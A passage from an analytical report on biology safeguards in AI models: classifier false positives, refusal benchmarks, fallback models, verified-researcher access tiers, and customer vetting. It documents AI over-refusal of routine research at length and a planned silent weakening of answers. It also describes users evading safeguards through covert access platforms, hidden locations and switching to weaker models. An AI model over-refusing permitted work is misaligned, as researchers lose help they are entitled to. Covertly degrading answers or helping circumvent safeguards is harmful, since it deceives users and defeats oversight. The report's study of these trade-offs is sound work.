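Anthropic kept the block on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biology fallbacks could have fallen by 85% without any improvement for professional biologists. Suppose that, of every 100 biology fallbacks before August, 85 came from patients and students and 15 from researchers. A classifier that let all the patients and students through but still blocked every researcher would cut fallbacks by 85%. These proportions are invented, but Anthropic published no breakdown that would rule them out.

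Anthropic also gave no figure to support its claim that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. It didn't say how many harmful test requests the old and new versions had each caught, how large the test was, or whether the new version was easier to jailbreak. The safety margin existed partly to catch dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones, so narrowing it could let more of them reach Fable 5, unless the retrained classifier had also become better at detecting them. An outside group could check by running the same set of harmful and harmless requests through both versions, if Anthropic gave it access to the old one.

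A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a similar improvement in cybersecurity, with 60% fewer false positives. It attributed part of the reduction to a decision to let the model find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Because that part came from a narrower rule, the 60% is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier had become more accurate. In biology, Anthropic instead announced an access programme for scientists.

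### How an average hides the burden

In the earlier invented example, 5,000 false flags in 10 million conversations gave an overall rate of 0.05%. Suppose that 2% of the conversations concern biology and that all the false flags are in those conversations. The rate among biology conversations is then 5,000 in 200,000, or 2.5%. If all the flags are in virology conversations, and these make up a tenth of the biology conversations, the rate among them is 25%.

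| Where the 5,000 false flags fall | Conversations | False-positive rate | False flags for a person with 20 such conversations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all subjects | 10,000,000 | 0.05% | One in about eight years |
| Biology only | 200,000 | 2.5% | One every two months |
| Virology only | 20,000 | 25% | Five a month |

The classifier and the developer's headline figure are the same in all three rows. A virologist in the bottom row would reasonably stop using the product for work, which would slightly lower the overall false-positive rate.

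Anthropic's launch figure, of blocks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, doesn't show how often requests in a particular field were blocked. If 2% of sessions were about biology, Anthropic could have blocked all of them and still stayed under 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, which tried to evaluate Fable 5 in June, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be correct, since Anthropic's covers sessions on every subject, but a biologist deciding whether to subscribe would have needed the one from Vals AI.

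### What independent tests found

Several groups outside the large developers measured refusals in biology during 2026. Their main benchmarks tested earlier Claude models rather than Fable 5, but these included Opus 4.8, the model to which Fable 5 first sent its blocked questions.

Most models rarely refuse plainly harmless questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that SecureBio later ran on GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 398 prompts that a public model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. The researchers put every prompt to each of 52 models ten times, and three other models judged whether each reply contained what the prompt asked for. Most of the 52 answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3% and 78.7%. The harmless prompts they refused were mostly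 about risky subjects, such as virology and biosafety, and seldom about general biology.

Models that refused a larger share of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of the harmless ones, which suggests a trade-off, though not a fixed one. Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the harmful prompts, close to the 95.5% its predecessor Opus 4.7 refused, but was still in a group of models that answered between 86.3% and 89.4% of the harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusal rate on harmful prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, while its score on harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two points. At least some of the over-refusal in the stricter models was therefore avoidable.

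*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolates how the target of a protein-design request affects whether a model refuses it. It contains 47 sets of three requests, and only the target changes within a set. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to the human protein EGFR, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

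Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of wrong refusals from the rate of right ones, because neither a high nor a low refusal rate is good in itself. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier Opus versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests. Its additional refusals must have been of safer requests, which fits its poor result on BioTIER.

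Even a good J doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place. In this benchmark, refusing the request about the *Staphylococcus* toxin improves the score, but a protein that binds to a toxin might well be the start of an antidote.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a biologist's everyday work. It tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can open files, on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. One routine task is a request for small proteins that would bind to cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One invented task is a request to produce an unnamed protein, which the agent can discover is toxic by reading the attached file.

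Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates for both. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model began reasoning. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), and the researchers conclude that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology.

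Their design exaggerates this somewhat, since the experts chose routine tasks full of alarming terms and kept such terms out of the hazardous ones. They also say that an ideal agent would not accept every routine task. Finding something that binds to cobra toxin is both toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic would probably count a block on it as correct. Much of the 74% may therefore reflect a disagreement about what should be blocked, and better classifiers won't resolve that.

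When harmless requests are blocked because of classifier error, a classifier trained on biomedical text makes fewer of these errors. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares two filters on 300 requests about non-toxic proteins. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety filter, blocked 11.3% of them, while a classifier built on a model already trained on biomedical text blocked 1.0%. The specialised classifier also let through fewer harmful requests. A third classifier, trained on the same examples but without the earlier biomedical training, prevented about as much harm as the specialised one but badly reduced the protected models' scores on an ordinary biology exam.

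The evidence on chemistry and medicines is thinner. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Noever and McKee, who asked four older models about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a weekend hackathon project, found that some small models refused questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms more often than questions about hazardous biology. Psilocybin is illegal in most circumstances, but it isn't a weapon, and American regulators have given it a status meant to speed up promising treatments. The study is preliminary and its models were tiny, but it suggests that filters can also go wrong by treating whatever is illegal or notorious as dangerous.

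### A weaker answer instead of none

A flagged request can be refused or passed to a fallback model, and the difference matters a great deal to the user. In Vals AI's tests with fallback switched on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second among the models tested. When Vals AI counted every blocked question as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56% and Fable 5 ranked 94th. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, therefore correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable 5's classifiers had blocked them. For a student with a question like these, fallback removes most of the harm of a false positive.

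Having an Opus model answer blocked requests is less useful to a researcher. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. This is a fair indication of what a biologist loses when Opus answers instead, although the judges worked for the company that made both models.

The researcher may not get an answer from Opus either, because it has its own safeguards. In Wintermute and colleagues' test, Opus models refused routine laboratory analyses more often than any other models. Opus 4.8, to which Fable 5 passed virology questions, was one of the strictest models then available.

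Fallback can also disrupt work that has nothing to do with biology. The apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page. Someone who asks one question about a toxin during a long programming session could therefore lose the better model for programming too. Switching back may fail because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation instead.

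When a request is blocked, developers who build on the Claude API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The API returns the status code that normally means success and records the refusal only as the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could store an empty reply as if it were a valid result. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal ends an entire run in automated protein design, because each step needs the output of the one before.

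Blocked requests can cost biologists more than some other users. If a cybersecurity classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has written anything, Anthropic doesn't charge for it. If a biology classifier blocks a request at the same point, Anthropic charges for the request and separately for Opus's answer, with a credit for part of the cost of reprocessing the conversation. The company says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges, though it doesn't count a vaccine researcher's blocked questions as false positives.

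As an alternative to refusal and fallback, OpenAI has trained models to give as much of an answer as is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusal in biology forces a choice between blocking many legitimate questions and risking dangerous detail. OpenAI tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In a controlled comparison, the new training was as safe as training to refuse and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Researchers who need the omitted detail still cannot get it from the model.

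### Results from a different model

Fallback also makes it harder to know which model a benchmark result describes. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index in place of Fable 5, mostly on science questions, and published a score that combined both models' answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the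 logs to find out which model they had tested.

Scientists who use the model in their research face the same difficulty. A team that classifies 10,000 abstracts with Fable 5 may find that Opus handled the ones about viruses. Any difference between the virus abstracts and the rest could then come from the change of model. The team can correct for this if it recorded which model classified each abstract, but a repeat of the study may still divide the abstracts differently between the two models, because Anthropic can retune the classifier that redirects requests at any time.

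The switch in biology was visible, but for requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic dropped the plan the day after the launch, following protests from researchers, and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. A scientist who doesn't know that a safeguard was triggered can't report the false positive, and may publish the weakened answer as the best the model could do.

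## Access tiers for verified researchers

An access tier is a level of permission that gives approved users fewer restrictions than the public has. For example, a virologist whose questions Fable 5.2 keeps passing to an older model can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic can help her without building anything new if it decides to trust her.

An access tier specifies who may apply, what it unlocks, what conditions apply, and when access ends. The end date matters because people change jobs and projects. A scientist who joined a tier to develop a vaccine may still have her password after moving to a company that nobody has checked.

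Giving scientists cheaper access to a model does not create an access tier. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (August 2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, and the company also gives free credits to academic and nonprofit researchers. The credits don't cover models that are closed to the public, so a virologist who receives them still faces the same restrictions as the public.

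### OpenAI's tiers for its general models

OpenAI designed an access programme to accompany the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. The programme's help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Only selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI can join, and they must request an application from their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model.

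Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. This presumably restores some of the practical steps that OpenAI trained its public models to leave out. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks and monitors for abuse. The page gives no end date for access.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the much fuller contract for a second route. This route also covers OpenAI's general-purpose models, but an organisation doesn't need an existing agreement to apply. The applicant must have authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching, and each customer may do only what it described in its application. The page doesn't list which blocks OpenAI lifts, so a pharmacologist has to apply without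 knowing whether the models would answer her questions.

OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who oversees access and responds to insider threats. They should also have basic controls against misuse by their own staff, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused or compromised its access.

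The contract has no fixed term. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and it can change the terms by posting an update. A laboratory that plans a three-year project around the model could therefore suddenly lose access. But OpenAI has a good reason to want this power, because it needs to be able to close a stolen account immediately.

### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

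In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable models for biology to GPT-Rosalind. The October version, GPT-Rosalind-6, refused only about a third as many questions on biological risk as GPT-6 Astra did, which is a rare measure of what a biology tier unlocks.

In its June action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to give trusted institutions stronger model capabilities for clearly beneficial work, monitor how they use them, and keep the ability to narrow or revoke access "as circumstances change". For government users, it plans to limit access to authorised people working on defined tasks and to have experts review the model's scientific output.

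OpenAI's plan excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined by the US order of May 2025 or any later US framework. The exclusion covers designing, planning and troubleshooting such research as well as conducting it, so it applies when scientists would consult a model. Because the government's definition is vague, a vaccine researcher may not be able to tell whether her work is an approved use, even after OpenAI has approved her institution.

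OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 for people building defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, universities, nonprofit groups, government-affiliated teams and small or medium-sized companies can apply for free API access to GPT-Rosalind. Applicants describe their project, budget, biosecurity precautions and access controls. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive. Unsuccessful applicants get no detailed feedback but may revise and resubmit their proposals.

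OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, as one of the first participants. The company looks at what a sequence would do, which could catch a new design that a list of known pathogens would miss. Someone testing such a system would want to know which dangerous sequences get past it, and so would a weapon maker. The model's restrictions for public users would therefore probably block parts of the project, even though it is plainly defensive.

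OpenAI also extended GPT-Rosalind to selected American and allied government partners with public health or biodefence missions. In the same announcement, it named several institutions that were using the model or soon would be. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was studying how AI could help it develop medical countermeasures. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to use the model to screen mutant enzymes faster, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was working on faster vaccines, including for an ongoing Ebola outbreak.

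OpenAI wants participants in Rosalind Biodefense to share their findings early and distribute their work for the greatest public benefit. That is a sensible condition for free access to a valuable model, but it can conflict with security. A team that discovers a weakness in DNA screening should probably tell the screening companies before it tells the public.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

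When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology restriction in August 2026, it had no comparable programme open to professional biologists. On *Claude Mythos access*, a sign-up page from that month, Anthropic promised only to notify organisations that might be eligible. In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. At first, only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the government to extend access within the US and abroad.

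By mid-November the programme also covered Anthropic's newest model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life sciences researchers can apply for access to the model's advanced capabilities, and Anthropic provides the model to organisations it has vetted. In September, Anthropic had described the programme as a set of safeguards suited to professional research and development, with all its other safeguards still in place. An approved biologist would therefore still face the restrictions on cybersecurity.

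Press accounts of the programme describe two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a team and comes up for renewal every year. A high-risk grant covers a single project, removes the life-science blocks and comes up for renewal every six months. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't specify which grant a scientist needs to use that model.

Tying the riskier permission to one project makes misuse easier to notice. If a team has permission to design antibodies against one virus, a question about a different virus looks odd. A reviewer could infer very little from the same question if the team had permission to do biology research in general. The shorter renewal period also gives Anthropic an earlier chance to remove people who have left the project.

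Anthropic keeps prompts to Mythos models and their answers for 30 days by default to monitor them. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and runs automated checks there. Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets some customers in its cybersecurity programme keep an existing arrangement under which it stores no data. It mentions no such exception for life scientists, so a drug company with strict confidentiality rules may have to wait for the new system.

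Researchers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic's approved partners lost access to Mythos 5 during the export controls of June 2026, and Anthropic restored it for some American organisations only after the government agreed.

### The five programmes compared

| Programme | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
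| OpenAI Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers | Biosafety and security controls, monitoring | No date stated |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose that fits their mission | General models for approved biology work | Insider controls, 24-hour notice of misuse, indemnity | Whenever OpenAI decides |
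| GPT-Rosalind | Approved research organisations, plus selected US and allied government partners | OpenAI's most capable biology models | Approved uses only, monitoring, no dangerous gain-of-function research | No date stated, but OpenAI can narrow or revoke access |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams worldwide with defensive projects | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | Biosecurity and access plans, sharing of results | No date stated |
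| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences professionals, at first only in US organisations | Mythos models with safeguards suited to research | Vetting, 30-day data retention by default | Renewal yearly or every six months, according to press accounts |

OpenAI is more explicit about the customer's duties, while Anthropic's programme sets a clearer time limit on approval. A renewal date makes the developer reconsider each approval even when nobody has reported a problem, whereas discretionary revocation depends on someone noticing a change. The two methods would work better together, because an annual review is far too slow to deal with a stolen password.

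The cyber equivalents are more finely divided. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks and check their own systems for weaknesses. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test, and individual researchers can't yet apply for it. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and telecom networks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. To measure the difference access makes, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded, while under Red Team Access they blocked none and the model completed 34. Defense Access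 therefore still blocks most attacks, which is reassuring because most companies that apply need no help with them. Scientists and critics would learn much more from a similar test in biology, with the same requests at every level of access, than from a list of approved purposes.

### What scientists gain from a tier

An access tier can eliminate false positives for the users who get most of them without changing the classifier for anyone else. In the earlier hypothetical example, all the false positives were in virology conversations, so moving every virologist to such a tier would eliminate the false positives. A tier also gives the developer information that even a retrained classifier couldn't find in the request, such as the user's institution and project.

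Anthropic's work on protein design suggests how valuable this can be. The company used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 targets, and outside organisations tested them. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. For three targets, Anthropic reported that its designs bound ten times as strongly as the best designs in a set of public competitions. One was a surface protein of the Nipah virus, for which a strong binder could be the first step towards a treatment. That comparison covered only designs for one part of the protein, and an outside entry for another part had done about as well as Anthropic's.

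A public user who asked Fable 5.1 for the same help would get an Opus model. The loss might be small if the Opus model had no restrictions of its own. In a 24-hour protein-design test from November, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. At least on this test, removing the restrictions seems to matter more than having the newest model. A developer could offer an intermediate tier that lifts the blocks on an older model, and most biologists might lose little by using it.

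Averaged across the sciences, an access tier makes almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, but in September it reported a standard error of about four points for scores on this test, so the gap could be chance. Like the average rate of blocks, these overall scores don't show the effect on virologists.

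Another argument against tiers is that they make developers complacent. Once biologists can apply for an exemption, the developer has less reason to make the public restriction more precise, and scientists who don't qualify are left with a crude one. Anthropic's record is mixed. It narrowed the public restriction in August, before the programme opened, but then offered professional biologists the programme instead of narrowing the restriction further. How far the programme excuses the remaining restriction depends on how many of these biologists it admits.

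### Managed access and downloadable tools

Before these programmes existed, Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep control of an AI system while letting people use it, usually through the cloud. The developer could then stop dangerous capabilities from spreading while keeping safe ones available. Access tiers apply this idea person by person, since the developer can decide that a capability is safe in one laboratory and dangerous elsewhere.

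The method works only if the developer runs the model, but many specialised AI tools for biology are available to download. Anthropic used open-source tools for designing and folding proteins in its work with Mythos 5.1. It also used Mythos 5.1 to speed up seven open-source biology models by up to 2.5 times. One of them was Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences.

A tier can still restrict the general-purpose model that chooses these tools, runs them and interprets their results. This protects best against people who couldn't operate the tools without help. A well-resourced group with its own computational biologists could still use them, though somewhat more slowly.

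### How much harm a tier can let back in

An access tier is worth having if it restores more benefit than harm. In one version of the earlier invented example, blocking biology lost 30 units of benefit but removed 80% of the added expected harm, H. Suppose a tier returns 20 of those 30 units to scientists but also restores some of the harm the block had removed.

At H = 30, the block removes 24 units of harm. The tier improves on the block if it allows less than 83% of that harm to return (20 ÷ 24), which even careless vetting might achieve. At H = 200, the block removes 160 units, and the limit falls to 12.5% (20 ÷ 160).

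A more dangerous model therefore needs a much stricter tier, unless its benefit to scientists grows as fast as its danger. A programme that was safe enough for last year's model may be too loose for this year's, even if nobody has abused it. This is a good reason to review approvals whenever the developer adds a new model to the tier. Anthropic's cyber programme does something similar. Existing members of Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for cyber defenders, move to the highest tier without reapproval, but only for the models they already use.

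### Stolen accounts

Anthropic's red-teaming suggests that it is hard to get past a public model's classifiers, but an attacker who has the password to a verified researcher's account with no biology blocks can get help without bypassing them. The restriction is then only as secure as the passwords at a university or small company, and some of these institutions protect passwords poorly.

The more accounts a tier has, the more likely it is that at least one will be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 10% in a tier with 1,000 accounts and about 63% in a tier with 10,000. Most thieves want money or free computing, not help with pathogens, so the chance of a weapons programme gaining access is lower. Still, admitting more scientists increases both the good a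 tier does and the difficulty of securing it.

OpenAI's 24-hour rule helps only after the customer has noticed something wrong. If a beginner needs weeks of advice to make progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic assumed in 2025, cutting off access within a few days of the theft would deny the thief most of the benefit. But a skilled group might need only a few answers, which it could get in an afternoon. So developers also have to monitor approved accounts for signs such as a sudden change in subject, location or volume of use.

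When OpenAI names its partners, outsiders can judge whether it has chosen sensibly, but thieves also learn whose accounts to target, which makes theft slightly more likely. Such names are probably still worth publishing, at least for large institutions, because an attacker could guess most of them anyway.

### Insiders

An insider already has access and doesn't need to steal it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, almost any access programme would have approved the attacker.

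Such insiders are rare, but they are also the most able to use what a model gives them. Unlike the novices in the laboratory trial, they have the training to do the practical work, as well as a laboratory and a plausible reason to order materials. A tier therefore gives the most capable help to the group with the fewest other obstacles. However, a trained virologist with a laboratory may need the model less, so the uplift could be small.

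OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for insiders. It suggests, among other precautions, separating the duties of people in privileged roles so that no one person both uses the access and checks how it is used. These precautions are the right kind, but OpenAI relies largely on the customer's statement that they exist. A false statement breaches the contract, and OpenAI can ask for documents at any time.

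The contract also requires customers to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to this. The clause should encourage universities to supervise their staff, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe such as a pandemic, because no university could pay for the damage.

Anthropic's new data arrangements are better suited to detecting misuse of stolen accounts than misuse by insiders. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer carries out any human review by default. It knows its own projects and staff, so it can quickly spot a login that doesn't fit them. But an insider's colleagues may trust his explanation, and a dishonest company would be reviewing itself. There is a strong case for letting someone outside the customer's organisation see the flagged conversations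 when the customer has been granted access to high-risk biology capabilities.

### Mistaken approvals

The developer can also approve someone it should have rejected, since a real laboratory post doesn't guarantee a harmless purpose. Anthropic, for example, has said it blocked working researchers over possible weapons work (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Access tiers therefore depend heavily on how well the developer can judge identity and purpose.

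Some approvals become inappropriate only after they are granted. A company that joined to develop vaccines may be sold, or a project on a harmless virus may move to a dangerous one. OpenAI requires customers to report material changes to their applications, but this relies on their honesty. Renewal reviews catch some unreported changes, provided that someone compares the past year's requests with the original plan and doesn't just confirm that the organisation still exists.

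The more blocks a developer removes for approved researchers, the more damage a mistaken approval can do. A developer can limit this damage by keeping some blocks for everyone in the tier. OpenAI does this in its Special Access Program, which still blocks answers associated with weaponisation. Approved scientists should rarely need such answers, so the remaining block hardly hinders their work.

### The published record

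Anthropic and OpenAI don't include the number of applicants, the share approved or the number of accounts closed for misuse in their descriptions of their biology programmes, so outsiders can't tell from these pages whether a programme serves a dozen laboratories or a thousand. Anthropic said in September only that it had enrolled its first participants. OpenAI refers to "the quantity of applications we receive" for Rosalind Biodefense but doesn't give a figure.

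Anthropic has disclosed more about the benefits of restricted access in cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were critical or high in severity. The figures probably understate the total because they cover only some of the partners. They are good evidence that trusted users can accomplish a great deal with a restricted model, but they don't measure how often anyone misused the access.

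Biology is unlikely to produce such quick results, since a drug takes years to test. But a developer could publish other figures within months, such as how many applicants it approved, how long they waited, how many approvals it later withdrew and how quickly it noticed each problem, all without naming any customer. Together with the number of accounts in each tier, these figures would give outsiders a first estimate of how much risk verified access reintroduces.

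## Customer vetting and the judgement of purpose

Customer vetting means checking who a user is, where they work and what they intend, before or during access. The developer most wants to know what the user will do with the answers, but it can't check this directly and has to infer it from the user's identity, affiliation, location, stated purpose and conduct over time.

### What each check can show

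Confirming a customer's identity lets the developer hold that person responsible and helps it keep out people it has already banned, but it doesn't show what the customer plans to do. Bruce Ivins, the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, could have passed an identity check under his own name.

Affiliation shows that an institution employs the user, and usually that somebody there supervises the work. Checking it is most useful against amateurs working alone, who would struggle to pass. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's chief threat was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. A state can pass an affiliation check easily, because it can give its weapons scientists real jobs at a real institute.

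A user's location determines whether the developer offers them its service. Anthropic blocks Claude in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But all of a country's scientists share that location, so a developer can learn very little about any one of them from it.

A stated purpose is easy to invent. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a China-based user who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while working on an anti-torpedo weapon. An honest statement can also be wrong. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed that their work was basic or defensive because nobody had told them its overall goal. It is still worth asking customers their purpose, because the developer can compare the answer with their later requests.

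Conduct over time is the best of the five kinds of evidence, but the developer can collect it only after giving the user access. It can also look harmless when the user isn't. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

### From documents to monitoring

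Vetting usually starts with documents. The developer can confirm that the applicant's organisation exists, that the applicant works there and that they have authority to sign for it. It can then compare the proposed project with the applicant's publications and funding. For example, a virologist who wants help with a virus they have published on for ten years is easy to believe.

The developer can also ask for proof that the institution has reviewed the project. In the United States, institutions that receive federal health research money for work with recombinant DNA must have a biosafety committee to review that work. The committee's approval shows that the project exists and that competent people have read the plan. But these committees mainly consider whether a laboratory can do the work safely, not whether the sponsor has another use in mind. A committee at a state laboratory is also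 unlikely to reject the state's own project. Work done entirely on a computer, such as redesigning a toxin, may never come before a committee.

After approval, the developer monitors what the customer does. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Investigators then review the activity and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind it. They can read weeks of conversations as a whole, so they are more likely than a classifier to notice a plan that no single request reveals. They can do this only if the developer has kept the conversations, which is why Anthropic counts data retention among the requirements for safe access.

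### What DNA synthesis firms have learned

Companies that make DNA to order have vetted customers for much longer than AI developers have. In 2006 James Randerson, a journalist at The Guardian, had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home in London. Since 2010, American guidance has asked suppliers to screen the sequence and the customer. The larger firms follow a similar protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A firm confirms the customer's identity and institution and looks for warning signs, such as an odd delivery address. If the sequence matches a dangerous pathogen, the firm asks what the customer wants it for and may request proof of biosafety approval.

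Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this system in 2023 with the FBI's approval. They placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. The researchers said the organisation that placed the orders did no laboratory work, which a careful customer check might have revealed.

The result is worrying, but it mostly measures how sequence screening and customer screening work together. The firms question customers closely only when a sequence raises an alarm, so a disguised order gets only the basic check. The test provides little evidence of how well a firm judges a customer it already suspects.

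An AI developer that vets people only after its classifier flags them would have the same weakness, without some of a DNA firm's advantages. The firm ships a physical product to an address and can hold an order for a few days while someone makes a phone call, whereas a chatbot's users expect an answer in seconds.

### Five cases from Anthropic

In its September report, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. To the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. All five users hid that they were using Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it withheld the names of the countries and institutions and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

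The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to find changes that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic became more suspicious because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

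Anthropic investigated even though its classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to AI models. It banned the associated accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya research. The papers described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

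The second case concerned how avian influenza adapts to mammals. A researcher with credible institutional backing exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, planning studies, analysing data and editing text. Anthropic was concerned about the work, which it classed as research on a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and about the researcher's efforts to stay anonymous. The plan seemed to be at a very early stage. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged that the two models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

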